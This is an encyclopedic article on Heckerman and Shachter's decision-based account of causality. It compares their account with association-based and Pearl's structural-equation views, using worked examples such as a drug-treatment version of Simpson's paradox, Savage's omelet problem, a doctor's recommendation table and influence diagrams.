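# Decision-based accounts of causality in artificial intelligence

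## Observing, acting and the parts of a decision problem

Decision-based accounts of causality define cause and effect by what a decision maker's choices could change. On such an account, the claim that smoking causes lung cancer holds, roughly, if a person who can choose whether to smoke believes that her health could turn out differently depending on her choice. The main version comes from David Heckerman of Microsoft Research and Ross Shachter of Stanford University, who brought together artificial intelligence and decision analysis, the applied study of how to choose under uncertainty. In *A Decision-Based View of Causality*, which first appeared in 1994, Heckerman and Shachter (2013) asked what people use the notion of causality for, setting aside the long-debated philosophical question of what it is. They answered that people use it to predict the effects of actions. Their longer 1995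 paper, *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, gave the idea its full mathematical form.

The decision-based definition of "x causes y" has two more familiar alternatives. Some people define a cause by observed association, such as the higher rate of lung cancer among smokers. Others take the notion of cause for granted and build on it, as Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines did in their 1993 work on causal graphs. The decision-based view is not the mainstream one today. *Causal Inference* (2025) reviews three foundational frameworks and only briefly describes the related decision-theoretic approach of the statistician Philip Dawid.

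### Why association is not enough

Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients, half of them severe cases and half mild. Severe patients take a certain drug with probability 0.8, mild patients with probability 0.2. In severe cases the chance of recovery is 0.5 with the drug and 0.3 without it. In mild cases it is 0.9 with the drug and 0.7 without it. If the numbers of patients match these probabilities exactly, the records look like this:

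| | Took the drug | Of these, recovered | Did not take it | Of these, recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 200 | 100 | 30 |
| Mild | 100 | 90 | 400 | 280 |
| All patients | 500 | 290 (0.58) | 500 | 310 (0.62) |

In the records, people who took the drug recovered 4 percentage points less often than people who did not. Suppose someone must decide whether to give the drug to every patient or to none. If everyone takes it, the expected recovery rate is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70. If no one takes it, the rate is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.50. The drug therefore raises the expected recovery rate by 20 percentage points, despite the lower rate among those who took it in the records.

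The recovery rates within each group are the same in both calculations, and only the weights differ. Of the 500 people who took the drug, 80% were severe cases, so the rate among takers is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58. Among the others only 20% were severe, which gives 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.62. A policy of treating everyone does not change how many patients are severe, so its forecast has to use the shares in the whole population, half and half. Write x for the treatment, y for recovery and s for severity. The records then give

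P(y | x) = Σₛ P(y | x, s) P(s | x),

while the forecast for the policy is

Σₛ P(y | x, s) P(s).

Statisticians call such reversals Simpson's paradox. Pearl (2014), in *Graphical Models for Probabilistic and Causal Reasoning*, traces the discovery to Karl Pearson in 1899.

The forecast of 0.70 depends on assumptions about s that are not in the table. *Causal diagrams for empirical research* (Pearl, 1995) gives conditions under which averaging over s with the population weights yields the effect of a treatment. Roughly, the treatment must not affect s, and s must account for every other source of association between treatment and outcome. Severity before treatment plausibly meets both conditions. But the same numbers could come from a study in which "severe" and "mild" stand for high and low blood pressure a week after treatment, the drug raises blood pressure, and takers and non-takers were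 alike at the start. The high readings would then be part of the drug's effect. The right forecast would be 0.58 if everyone takes the drug and 0.62 if no one does, so the same 1,000 records would support the opposite policy.

Heckerman and Shachter's own example is similar. Smoking and lung cancer are associated, which could be because smoking causes lung cancer or because a gene causes both the disease and the desire to smoke. Starting to smoke would raise a person's chance of getting lung cancer under the first explanation but not the second.

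The general reason for this gap is that a probability distribution determines, through Bayes' rule, how to revise beliefs after any observation, but not after an action. Pearl makes this point with the example of a barometer in his 1994 paper *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* (Pearl, 2013). Someone who observes a low reading has reason to expect a storm, but someone who forces the barometer to the same reading learns nothing about the weather. Bayes' rule would treat the two cases alike if applied only to the fact that the barometer shows that reading.

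### Acts, states and consequences

Heckerman and Shachter take their basic vocabulary from the statistician L. J. Savage. In Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972), a book whose first edition came out in 1954, a person offers to finish an omelet for which someone else has just broken five good eggs into a bowl, and must decide what to do with a sixth egg, which may be rotten. There are three acts open to her:

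| Act | If the sixth egg is good | If the sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelet | no omelet, five good eggs destroyed |
| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelet, a saucer to wash | five-egg omelet, a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelet, one good egg destroyed | five-egg omelet |

The columns are states of the world. Savage defines a state as a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant. The entries are consequences, by which he means anything that may happen to the person.

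Each cell holds exactly one consequence, so the act and the state together determine the outcome. The cook may be unsure whether she will eat an omelet, but only because she is unsure about the state. If she is also unsure whether one rotten egg would spoil a six-egg omelet, Savage enlarges the list of states. Two conditions of the egg and two answers to that question make four states, and in each of them the act again determines the consequence. He treats later choices in a similar way, counting "Break it into the bowl, and in case of disaster have toast" as a single act, so that one decision can cover a whole plan.

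Briggs (2014), in *Decision Theory, Lecture 1*, describes states as up to the world, outside the chooser's direct control, and sufficient to determine the effects of her actions on the things she cares about. A critic could object to the word "effects", since a person may need causal knowledge to list such states.

In the omelet problem the states come readily to mind, and the cook can look at the egg. Often neither is true. Heckerman and Shachter show how to construct the states from the acts and consequences instead. Take a smoker who can continue or quit and who will or will not get cancer. Four states cover her case:

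- she gets cancer whatever she does
- she stays free of it whatever she does
- she gets it only if she continues
- she gets it only if she quits

In general, a problem with *a* acts and *c* consequences has at most *c* to the power *a* states to distinguish. The omelet problem has 6³ = 216 conceivable patterns, of which Savage's table includes two. The smoker can never observe for certain which of her four states is the true one, because she will see only what follows from the choice she makes.

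Savage defines an act as a function that assigns a consequence to each state. Heckerman and Shachter instead treat acts as basic. They start with acts, states, consequences and a rule that assigns a consequence to each pair of act and state, and they propose to define causation from these alone.

### Decision variables and chance variables

Few real problems fit in a table with three rows, so Heckerman and Shachter break acts and consequences into variables. A decision variable is one whose value the decision maker chooses. Someone dressing for work might choose a plain or striped shirt, jeans or corduroys, and tennis shoes or loafers. These are three decision variables, and an act is a choice of value for each of them, so there are eight possible acts.

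Every other variable is a chance variable. In the omelet problem, for example, the consequences break down into the number of eggs in the omelet (zero, five or six), the number of good eggs destroyed (zero, one or five) and whether there is a saucer to wash. The cook can influence some chance variables without choosing their values directly. The number of eggs in the omelet, for instance, depends on what she does.

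Whether a variable is a decision or a chance variable depends on whose decision problem it is. Whether a patient takes the drug is a chance variable for an analyst reading the hospital records, because the analyst did not choose it. It is a decision variable for a doctor about to treat a new patient of unknown severity. The analyst therefore uses the figure of 0.58 for a patient who turns out to have taken the drug, while the doctor uses 0.70 for a patient to whom she gives it.

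Variables also need precise definitions. Decision analysts check for this with the clarity test, which a variable passes if a clairvoyant who could see the past, present and future could state its value. "Cardiovascular status" fails, but the average diameter of the major coronary arteries, as shown by an angiogram one year from now, passes. "Recovery" in the drug example would need a similarly precise definition before a doctor could rely on any of the numbers.

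### Graphs, equations and interventions

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, proposed the main alternative to the decision-based definition. It rests on two technical ideas, the first of which is conditional independence. Two variables X and Y are independent given Z if learning Y does not change the probability of X for someone who already knows Z. In symbols, P(x | y, z) = P(x | z).

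A directed acyclic graph displays many such facts at once. It consists of nodes, one for each variable, and arrows between them, and no path along the arrows leads back to its starting point. The nodes from which arrows run into a variable are its parents. Pearl uses the example of a garden in which the season influences both rain and the use of a sprinkler, rain and sprinkler influence whether the pavement is wet, and wetness influences whether it is slippery. The graph then lets one write the probability of any combination of values as a product, with one factor for each variable given its parents:

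P(season) × P(rain | season) × P(sprinkler | season) × P(wet | rain, sprinkler) × P(slippery | wet).

For someone who already knows that the pavement is wet, learning the season doesn't help predict whether it is slippery. Rain and the sprinkler are independent given the season. Although neither influences the other, they become dependent once one also learns that the pavement is slippery, because ruling out rain then makes the sprinkler a more likely explanation.

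Such a graph can record independence correctly even if its arrows do not run from cause to effect. Verma and Pearl proved in 1990 that two graphs fit the same distributions if they link the same pairs of nodes and have the same places where arrows from two unlinked nodes meet. In the two stories about the hospital records, the arrow runs from s to the drug when s is severity, and from the drug to s when s is later blood pressure. Both graphs link every pair of variables, so they meet Verma and Pearl's condition, and no number of such records could be used to distinguish them.

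Pearl's second idea gives the arrows a causal meaning. In his structural equation model, each variable is a function of its parents and a random disturbance:

xᵢ = fᵢ(paᵢ, εᵢ).

Here paᵢ stands for the parents, which are now the variable's direct causes, and εᵢ is a disturbance that stands for whatever the investigator has left out. The disturbances are independent of one another. Pearl reads each equation as an autonomous physical mechanism that stays the same when other equations change. To find the effect of forcing a variable to a certain value, one replaces that variable's equation with the value and leaves the other equations alone. He calls this an atomic intervention and writes it "set", where much of his other work uses "do".

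Heckerman and Shachter restate the model with an extra variable, x̂, for each x:

x = f(parents of x, x̂, ε).

If x̂ is "idle", no one intervenes and the ordinary mechanism runs. If x̂ is set(x), the variable takes the chosen value regardless of its parents and its disturbance. In the hospital, the idle case corresponds to the product P(s) P(x | s) P(y | x, s), and conditioning on the drug gives 0.58. Setting the drug to "take" removes the factor P(x | s), because severity no longer influences who takes it, and the remaining factors give 0.70. Similarly, in the garden, seeing the sprinkler on is evidence of a dry season, but switching it on is not.

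The model gives the right answers if the graph is right. Heckerman and Shachter object to its foundations, because one must already know what an action causes to tell whether it is an atomic intervention.

### Three claims about decisions and causes

The decision-based view defines causation in terms of decisions, so to be a cause is to stand in a certain relation to what someone could choose. This is easy to confuse with two weaker claims, that people learn about causes through decisions and that they need causal knowledge to make decisions. By comparison, people learn the temperature from thermometers and need it to choose a coat, but neither thermometers nor coats define temperature.

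The claim about learning has considerable merit. Pearl grants that programs that search raw data for causal structure offer weaker guarantees than controlled randomized experiments do. But intervening is not the only way to learn, since anyone who knows the graph can calculate the 0.70 from the hospital's records without treating new patients. Heckerman and Shachter do not base their argument on learning. They analyze a one-time decision and set aside experiments with repeated measurements, though they think their framework extends to such experiments.

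*Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (2021), which sets out Dawid's approach, holds that a person choosing a treatment needs to know how outcomes would differ under the different treatments that could be imposed. Heckerman and Shachter go further and claim that recognizing causes has no benefit for people who cannot intervene. That seems too strong. Pearl offers missing data as a counterexample. A statistician who only wants to draw conclusions from incomplete records must know why the entries are missing, and that is a causal question even if no one plans to act on the answer.

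Neither claim settles how causality should be defined. A person can believe in randomized trials, agree that planning requires causal knowledge, and still hold with Pearl that causal statements describe mechanisms in the world. Heckerman and Shachter write in their 1994 paper that their definition does more to let people model actions than to explain the fundamental notion of causality. If their definition is right, what causes what depends on which decisions are available and on what the decision maker believes, but a person can run a trial or choose a treatment without accepting that.

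## Cause defined by what a choice could change

Heckerman and Shachter define cause by a property that makes causal knowledge useful. If x causes y, they write in their 1994 paper, then any intervention that leads to the same value of x will also lead to the same value of y. Someone who knows this can work out once how y depends on x and rely on the result for every decision that changes only x directly. For example, a doctor who knows how a drug affects recovery can use that knowledge whether she hands the patient a pill or writes a prescription, provided that the two differ only in whether the patient takes the drug.

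### Fixed sets

To state the property exactly, they first define when a choice makes no difference to a variable. Given a set of decision variables D, the fixed set F(D) contains every chance variable that takes the same value whatever the decision maker chooses. In their example, a person decides whether to smoke and whether to change her diet. Her genotype is in the fixed set because it will be the same whatever she chooses. Lung cancer is outside the set if she thinks smoking could make a difference to it.

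The conditional fixed set F(D | C) contains the variables that stay the same whatever she chooses, as long as the variables in C stay the same. Suppose she believes smoking and diet affect how long she lives only through lung cancer and the condition of her heart and arteries. Then length of life is in the conditional fixed set given those two variables.

"Given" means something different here than in probability. Someone who assesses P(x | C) imagines that she has already observed C. In a conditional fixed set, C may depend on the decisions, so she cannot observe it before she chooses. Instead, she imagines choosing and then observing C, and asks whether x could differ between two choices that lead to the same C.

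In general, no one can observe a variable outside the fixed set before the decision maker has chosen. Even the clairvoyant of the clarity test cannot, because there is not yet a fact to observe. Heckerman and Shachter count this in favor of their approach, since it agrees with the rule that an effect cannot precede its cause. The approach requires careful definitions, however. In the omelet problem, the number of eggs in the bowl before the cook acts is a different variable from the number afterwards, and she can observe only the earlier number before choosing.

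With these two notions they define causes as follows. A set C of decision and chance variables, not including x itself, is a set of causes for x with respect to D if it is a minimal set such that

- x is not in F(D), and
- x is in F(D | C).

"Minimal" means that no smaller set taken from C would meet the condition. This excludes superfluous variables, such as the color of the smoker's shoes. Requiring x to lie outside F(D) ensures that only variables the decisions can change have causes.

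### Limited unresponsiveness

In 1995 Heckerman and Shachter rebuilt the definition on Savage's acts, states and consequences. Write X[S, D] for the value that X takes in state S if the decision maker performs act D. Then Heckerman and Shachter say that X is unresponsive to D in states limited by Y if the decision maker believes that, for every possible state S and any two acts D₁ and D₂,

Y[S, D₁] = Y[S, D₂] ⟹ X[S, D₁] = X[S, D₂].

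This means that the decisions cannot change X without also changing Y. If Y is the empty set, the left side holds automatically, so the formula requires X to take the same value under every act in each possible state. X is then unresponsive to D, which corresponds to being in the fixed set. X is responsive if two acts would give it different values in at least one possible state.

The formula compares two acts within a single state. As with the smoker's four states, the decision maker can never check this comparison by observation. She has to answer a question such as "If my choice does not change Y, will X turn out the same?" Heckerman and Shachter assume that people find such questions easy, citing only their own experience with decision makers. The assumption is important because every causal statement in their framework depends on these answers.

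A set C of decision and chance variables that excludes x is a set of causes for x with respect to D if C is a minimal set such that x is unresponsive to D in states limited by C. Only chance variables have causes, because the decision maker controls the decision variables.

The 1995 definition no longer requires that the decisions be able to change x. If they cannot, the empty set is the smallest set that meets the condition, so it is the cause of x. Under the 1994 definition, such a variable has no set of causes. The two definitions mostly differ here in how they describe the same case. In *Pearl Causality and the Value of Control*, Shachter and Heckerman (2016) write that the cause of a patient's genotype is {} with respect to a treatment decision, and in the next sentence that the genotype has no cause.

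Heckerman and Shachter list six properties that follow from the formula. Here D is the set of all decisions, X and W are any sets of chance variables, and Y and Z are any sets of variables.

1. X is unresponsive in states limited by Y exactly when each variable in X is.
2. X is unresponsive in states limited by W exactly when X and W together are.
3. X is always unresponsive in states limited by D.
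4. If X is unresponsive in states limited by Y, it is also unresponsive in states limited by Y and Z together.
5. If X is unresponsive in states limited by Y and Z together, and Y is unresponsive in states limited by Z, then X is unresponsive in states limited by Z.
6. If X is responsive in states limited by Z, and W is unresponsive in states limited by Z, then X is responsive in states limited by W and Z together.

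Property 3 holds because two acts that agree on every decision variable are the same act. It guarantees that every chance variable has at least one set of causes, since one can start with all the decision variables and drop variables until no more can be removed. Property 5 holds because, in any given state, two acts that give Z the same value also give Y the same value, and acts that agree on both Y and Z also agree on X. Property 6 is the contrapositive of property 5.

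### The doctor's recommendation

The main worked example in the 1995 paper concerns a doctor who must either recommend a treatment or advise against it. The patient may or may not follow her advice, and he may or may not recover. There is one decision variable, the recommendation, and there are two chance variables, "taken" and "cured". Two acts and four possible consequences give 4² = 16 states:

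| State | If the doctor recommends it | If she advises against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Complier, helped | taken, cured | not taken, not cured |
| 2. Complier, hurt | taken, not cured | not taken, cured |
| 3. Complier, always cured | taken, cured | not taken, cured |
| 4. Complier, never cured | taken, not cured | not taken, not cured |
| 5. Defier, helped | not taken, not cured | taken, cured |
| 6. Defier, hurt | not taken, cured | taken, not cured |
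| 7. Defier, always cured | not taken, cured | taken, cured |
| 8. Defier, never cured | not taken, not cured | taken, not cured |
| 9. Always-taker, cured | taken, cured | taken, cured |
| 10. Always-taker, not cured | taken, not cured | taken, not cured |
| 11. Never-taker, not cured | not taken, not cured | not taken, not cured |
| 12. Never-taker, cured | not taken, cured | not taken, cured |
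| 13. (held impossible) | taken, cured | taken, not cured |
| 14. (held impossible) | taken, not cured | taken, cured |
| 15. (held impossible) | not taken, not cured | not taken, cured |
| 16. (held impossible) | not taken, cured | not taken, not cured |

A complier takes the treatment if and only if the doctor recommends it, and a defier does the opposite. "Helped" means that he recovers if and only if he takes it, and "hurt" means that he recovers if and only if he does not. (A later passage in the paper gives the always-takers the numbers 10 and 11, but in the table they are states 9 and 10.)

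To test whether "taken" is a cause of "cured", one looks in the table for a state in which "taken" is the same under both acts but "cured" differs. States 1 to 8 cannot violate the condition, because the formula compares only acts that give "taken" the same value, and in these states the patient takes the treatment under one act but not the other. In states 9 to 12, both "taken" and "cured" are the same under both acts, so the condition holds. States 13 to 16 all violate it. In state 13, for example, the patient takes the treatment either way but recovers only if the doctor recommends it, as he might if her encouragement cured him.

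The doctor in the example believes that her advice can affect recovery only by affecting whether the patient takes the treatment, so she gives states 13 to 16 a probability of zero. "Cured" is therefore unresponsive to the recommendation in states limited by "taken". The empty set does not meet this condition, because the patient's recovery depends on the recommendation in states 1, 2, 5 and 6, which makes "cured" responsive to it. This makes {taken} a minimal set, so "taken" is a cause of "cured" with respect to the recommendation.

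The same table shows that "cured" is not a cause of "taken", as long as the doctor considers at least one of states 3, 4, 7 and 8 possible. In each of these states, the patient's recovery is the same under both acts but he takes the treatment under only one of them, which violates the condition.

A doctor who considered state 13 possible could call the recommendation a cause of "cured", but not "taken". Economists and statisticians rule out such states when they use a recommendation, or a random assignment, to estimate the effect of a treatment that people can refuse. They assume that the recommendation or assignment affects the outcome only through the treatment. Angrist, Imbens and Rubin, from whose work Heckerman and Shachter adapted the example, call this assumption the exclusion restriction.

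Heckerman and Shachter also mention a weaker definition, in which particular values of a variable can be causes. Suppose the doctor thinks state 16 is possible but states 13 to 15 are not. She thinks that a patient who never takes the treatment may still recover because she recommended it. "Taken" is no longer a cause of "cured" for her, but the value "taken = yes" is, since any two acts under which the patient takes the treatment lead to the same outcome.

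The definition sets no requirement on the size or direction of a cause's effect. Four of the possible states are enough to make "cured" responsive, and in two of them the treatment does harm. "Taken" would still be a cause of "cured" if the doctor thought that the treatment hurt nine patients for every one it helped, or that it made a difference to only one patient in a million.

### Responsiveness and probability

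If X is unresponsive to D, then X is probabilistically independent of D. Each state fixes the value of X whatever the act, so learning which act was chosen gives no information about X. This step assumes that the choice is not evidence about the state. A smoker who suspects that a gene gives her both the urge to continue and a tendency to cancer might question that assumption.

An outcome can be responsive to a choice and still be independent of it. Suppose someone bets on the toss of a fair coin, and the person tossing it does not know her bet. In each of the two states, heads and tails, she wins with one bet and loses with the other, so winning is responsive to the bet. But her probability of winning is 1/2 whichever way she bets, so winning is independent of the bet. By the definition, the bet is a cause of winning even though it does not change her probability of winning.

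The same can happen with a drug. Suppose the doctor thinks that every patient is in state 1 or state 2, with equal probability. Every patient then follows her advice, and the recovery rate is one half whether or not she recommends the drug. The recovery rate would be the same in both groups of a large randomized trial, although each patient's recovery depends on whether he takes the drug. Inferring from such a result that the drug affects no one requires the converse as an extra assumption. Shachter and Heckerman note that people often make this assumption, and cite Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines as an example.

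Although plain unresponsiveness implies independence, limited unresponsiveness does not imply conditional independence. In *A Definition and Graphical Representation for Causality*, a shorter paper also from 1995, Heckerman and Shachter (2013) point out that "cured" and the recommendation may well be dependent given "taken", perhaps because some gene affects how a patient reacts to both advice and treatment.

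Some numbers make this clear. Suppose half of the patients are in state 1 (compliers whom the drug helps) and half are in state 10 (always-takers who do not recover). A gene that makes people insist on the drug and also makes the drug useless to them would produce this pattern. If the doctor recommends the drug, everyone takes it and half of the takers recover. If she advises against it, only the always-takers take it and none of them recover. So

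P(cured | taken, recommended) = 0.5 and P(cured | taken, advised against) = 0.

The recommendation therefore gives information about recovery even when we know that the patient took the drug. But "cured" is still unresponsive to the recommendation in states limited by "taken". The recommendation changes both variables in state 1 and neither in state 10. The probabilities differ because they compare different patients, whereas limited unresponsiveness compares two acts for the same patient. Someone who took the drug against advice must be an always-taker, but someone who took it on advice could be either an always-taker or a patient who takes it only when advised to.

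In 1994 Heckerman and Shachter claimed that a variable in the conditional fixed set given C must be conditionally independent of the decisions given C. They dropped this claim in their 1995 papers, and the two-state example shows why it is false. Checking data for conditional independence is therefore not enough to test a belief about limited unresponsiveness.

### Which decisions, and whose beliefs

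The definition departs most from ordinary usage by making causes relative to decisions. Heckerman and Shachter illustrate this with the claim that gender causes breast cancer. They imagine two decisions that would change gender, a sex-change operation at birth and microsurgery on the chromosomes at conception. Someone could believe that the operation would not affect whether a person gets breast cancer but that the microsurgery might, though only by changing gender. Given these beliefs, gender is a cause of breast cancer with respect to the microsurgery but not the operation. Heckerman and Shachter conclude that the unqualified claim does not make sense in this situation and that naming the decision makes it clearer.

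A critic could answer that the confusion comes from the word "gender", which would hardly pass the clarity test. If it refers to chromosomes, the operation does not change it, and if it refers to anatomy, the microsurgery changes something else as well. On this view the two decisions act on two different variables, and one could describe both without making causes relative to anything.

Their example from 1994 is less open to this reply. Suppose a person's only decision is whether to smoke, and she thinks smoking could give her lung cancer. Then {smoke} is a set of causes for lung cancer. Now suppose a retroviral therapy that can alter her genes becomes available, and she thinks her genotype also affects her risk. {smoke} is no longer a set of causes, but {smoke, genotype} is, because the therapy could change whether she gets cancer even if her decision about smoking stays the same. The causes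 changed because she has one more decision to make, even though the variables mean the same things and her lungs are no different.

Causes are also relative to a person's beliefs, because she decides which states are possible. Heckerman and Shachter imagine one person who thinks that smoking causes lung cancer and another who attributes the link to a gene. They call both people "correct", provided that each makes decisions consistent with her beliefs. Decision analysts usually treat probabilities the same way, and this approach suits someone helping a client think through a choice. It is less satisfying to anyone who wants to know whether smoking causes lung cancer. Evidence can lead either person to revise her view of the possible states, but the definition only turns those views into statements about causes.

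Defining cause relative to decisions lets people reason about causes locally, as Heckerman and Shachter put it in an early version of their work. Pearl and Verma, and Spirtes and his colleagues, required a causal explanation for every dependence in a model. In their accounts, if two variables are dependent, then one causes the other, or a chain of causal relations such as a common cause connects them. Under the decision-based definition, a doctor who cannot change her patient's genes does not have to explain why his genotype, his willingness to take the drug and his chances of recovery are related. She needs probabilities for the dependence and knowledge of what her recommendation could change.

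### Several causes, chains and loops

A variable can have more than one set of causes. In the medical example, {taken} and {recommendation} are each a set of causes of "cured". In the 1994 paper, {smoke} and {smoking pleasure, lung cancer} are each a set of causes for a smoker's utility (her overall valuation of what happens to her). These sets describe different stages of the same process, so one would expect both to qualify.

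Other results are harder to accept. Suppose a smoker's only decision is whether to continue, and she is certain that continuing will stain her fingers and quitting will leave them clean. The two acts then give her fingers different colors in every possible state. The condition for limited unresponsiveness applies only to different acts that give the fingers the same color, and since there are none, it holds trivially. Stained fingers are therefore a cause of lung cancer with respect to the decision to smoke.

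This result no longer holds if she can also bleach her fingers. If she bleaches them, they will be clean whether she continues smoking or quits, but in some possible state she would get cancer only if she continued. {stained fingers} therefore fails the test, while {smoke} still passes it. If smoking is her only decision, treating stained fingers as a cause does her no harm, because she can't change them separately. But it would mislead her about what would happen if she could bleach them. The definition distinguishes a cause from a reliable side effect only when the available decisions can change one without the other.

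Causation is transitive for single variables, so if x is a cause of y and y is a cause of z, then x is a cause of z. For example, the recommendation is a cause of "taken", and "taken" is a cause of "cured", so the recommendation is a cause of "cured". The proof uses Properties 4 and 5, which imply that z is unresponsive to the decisions in states limited by x. It also uses the fact that z must be responsive to the decisions, because y is a cause of z.

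Transitivity can fail for larger sets of causes, because the combined set may not be minimal. For example, lung cancer and smoking pleasure together are causes of the smoker's utility, and smoking is a cause of lung cancer. Replacing lung cancer with smoking gives {smoking pleasure, smoke}, which is not a set of causes for utility because {smoke} is enough by itself.

No variable can be a cause of itself, but two variables can be causes of each other. In the coin bet, let "match" be whether the coin lands the way the person bet. She wins if and only if there is a match, so neither variable can change without the other, and each is a cause of the other with respect to the bet. According to Heckerman and Shachter, any uncertainty removes this symmetry. If the person tossing the coin might cheat and refuse to pay, there is a possible state in which the bettor loses with either bet, although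 one bet matches and the other does not. A match is still a cause of winning, but winning is no longer a cause of a match.

That example is right, but the general claim is too strong. Suppose the person tossing the coin has decided to pay either for matches or for mismatches, and the bettor does not know which. She is now quite uncertain how matching relates to winning, but in each of the four possible states, switching her bet still changes both variables, so each is still a cause of the other. Uncertainty breaks the symmetry only if, in some possible state, one variable can change without the other.

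A second way to break the symmetry, according to Heckerman and Shachter, is to add a decision that controls winning and to which matching is unresponsive. The bleach example uses the same remedy, but it is not always available. They describe a thermally insulated cylinder of gas with a movable top. If the top moves freely, a person can set the pressure by placing weights on it, and pressure is a cause of volume with respect to that decision. If she fixes the top in place instead, she sets the volume, and volume is a cause of pressure. Under the laws of physics, she cannot set both at once.

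They use the cylinder to show that the two variables cannot always each have their own intervention, though they grant that the example does not strictly fit their framework, which covers only discrete variables. The example also shows a limit of the definition. When the weights are the decision maker's only decision, any two weights that produce the same volume also produce the same pressure, so volume is a cause of pressure even with respect to the weights. She has no second decision that would separate the two. The idea that the weights change the volume by changing the pressure has to come from outside the definition.

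### Genotypes and imaginary decisions

Every member of a set of causes must be something that the decisions can change. Heckerman and Shachter prove this for every chance variable w in a set C of causes for x. Let C′ be C without w. Since C is minimal, C′ is not enough, so in some possible state two acts give C′ the same value but give x different values. If w were unresponsive to the decisions, it would also have the same value under both acts, and so would the whole of C. But x would still differ, which contradicts the assumption that x is unresponsive in states limited by C. So w must be responsive.

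Suppose the doctor's patient has a gene that affects how he reacts to both her advice and the drug. Her recommendation cannot change his genotype, so under this definition his genotype does not count as a cause of anything. Heckerman and Shachter admit that this may seem unappealing, because people want to say that the gene is in some sense a cause of his recovery.

On this account, the decisions in D can be impractical or even impossible to carry out. If the doctor wants to ask about the gene, she can imagine deciding whether to give the patient retroviral therapy. It is then reasonable to say that {recommendation, genotype} is a set of causes for "taken" with respect to the recommendation and the therapy together. The recommendation alone is no longer enough, because the therapy could change how the patient responds to the recommendation. Similarly, to discuss whether gender causes breast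 cancer, one imagines a decision that changes a person's gender.

Imaginary decisions let the definition cover much of what people ordinarily say about causes. Without them, no one could have said under it, before gene therapy existed, that a gene caused a disease. They also make the source of some disagreements easier to find. Two people who disagree about whether gender causes breast cancer may discover that they were imagining different ways of changing gender.

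Whether something counts as a cause of an outcome depends on the effects people imagine a decision to have. Shachter and Heckerman show this with gene therapy. If the therapy affects recovery only through the patient's genotype and whether he takes the drug, then recovery is unresponsive to the decisions in states limited by those two variables. If the therapy also has a side effect on recovery, then {gene therapy, drug taken} is a set of causes for recovery, and {genotype, drug taken} is not. To claim that the genotype is a cause, one would have to imagine a therapy without the side effect. That requires a judgment about how the therapy works, which is the kind of judgment a definition of cause was supposed to explain.

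Real decisions can have unexpected side effects too. Shachter and Heckerman describe a system upgrade that fixes some bugs but introduces others, so the number of bugs fixed is not a cause of the system's quality with respect to the upgrade. People who install the upgrade will eventually find the new bugs, but they cannot discover the side effects of a therapy that is only imagined in the same way.

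Imaginary decisions also reduce the work saved by reasoning locally. If the recommendation is the only decision and the chance variables are "taken", "cured" and a genotype of two kinds, there are two acts and eight possible consequences, so at most 8² = 64 states. If the doctor adds an imaginary choice about therapy, there are four acts and up to 8⁴ = 4,096 states. She can rule most of them out by assumption, as she ruled out states 13 to 16, but each assumption is another belief about what would happen under acts that perhaps no one will ever perform. Heckerman and Shachter's evidence that people are comfortable with such questions comes from their work with decision makers, and may not apply to choices that nobody can make.

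## Influence diagrams that show causes, interventions and counterfactuals

Even small decision problems can have too many states to list practically. Adding one imaginary gene therapy to the doctor's problem raised the maximum number of states from 64 to 4,096. Decision analysts therefore often use an influence diagram, a directed acyclic graph in which some of the nodes are decisions. Ronald Howard and James Matheson invented it in the mid-1970s. In *Influence Diagram Retrospective*, Howard and Matheson (2005) recall that a single diagram replaced cumbersome decision trees, which need a branch for every choice and every outcome. In *Influence Diagrams*, Pearl (2005) argues that the original version had little influence on automated reasoning because it lacked a formal basis.

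An influence diagram does not necessarily show what causes what. Heckerman and Shachter found two ways in which an ordinary diagram fails to represent causation, and they developed canonical form, a special kind of influence diagram that avoids both. They used it to derive Pearl's equations and to answer questions about what would have happened if someone had acted differently.

### What the arcs mean

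Influence diagrams show decision variables as squares and chance variables as ovals. A double oval marks a chance variable whose parents determine its value completely. The arrows, which decision analysts call arcs, come in two kinds.

An information arc points to a decision and means that the decision maker will know the value of the variable at the other end when she chooses. In an example from Shachter and Heckerman, a firm decides how much stock to hold after it sees a sales forecast but before it sees the actual demand, so the diagram has an information arc to the inventory decision from the forecast but not from demand.

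A relevance arc points to a chance variable and concerns probability. To place these arcs, the decision maker first puts the chance variables in some order, x₁, …, xₙ. For each variable in turn, she selects a set of parents, Pa(xᵢ), from among the decisions and the earlier chance variables. The parents must make the rest irrelevant:

P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, D) = P(xᵢ | Pa(xᵢ)).

She then draws an arc from each parent to xᵢ. Multiplying the factors for all the variables, as in the garden example, gives the probability of every combination of outcomes under each act.

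Someone who leaves an arc out of an influence diagram claims that two variables are independent given certain others. For example, the 1994 paper by Heckerman and Shachter contains a diagram for a person deciding whether to smoke and whether to change her diet. It has no arc between lung cancer and the condition of her heart and arteries, which implies that the two are independent given smoking, diet and genotype. Heckerman and Shachter call this claim questionable.

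Drawing an arc commits the doctor to much less, since it only allows for a dependence. The arc's direction also depends partly on the order in which she happens to list the variables. If she lists "cured" before "taken", any arc between them will run from recovery to treatment.

She can still choose well, because the diagram gives her a probability for every outcome under every act. Heckerman and Shachter accept that these probabilities are enough for making decisions under uncertainty. They wanted a causal diagram mainly because an ordinary influence diagram cannot be used to answer counterfactual questions.

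### An arc without a cause and a cause without an arc

Suppose a gene raises the risk of both lung cancer and heart disease, smoking affects only the lungs, and diet affects only the heart. If the decision maker includes genotype in her diagram, heart disease needs arcs only from genotype and diet. If she leaves genotype out, heart disease also needs arcs from lung cancer and smoking. Lung cancer is evidence that she has the gene, and stronger evidence if she did not smoke, because smoking then cannot explain the cancer. Without these two arcs, the diagram would wrongly imply that, given her diet, heart disease is independent of lung cancer and smoking.

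In this example, the heart is unresponsive to her decisions in states limited by diet, so reading the arcs as causes would wrongly suggest that giving up smoking could change the condition of her heart. Similarly, in the doctor's problem, a diagram that omits genotype needs an arc to "cured" from the recommendation as well as from "taken", although the recommendation affects recovery only through the treatment.

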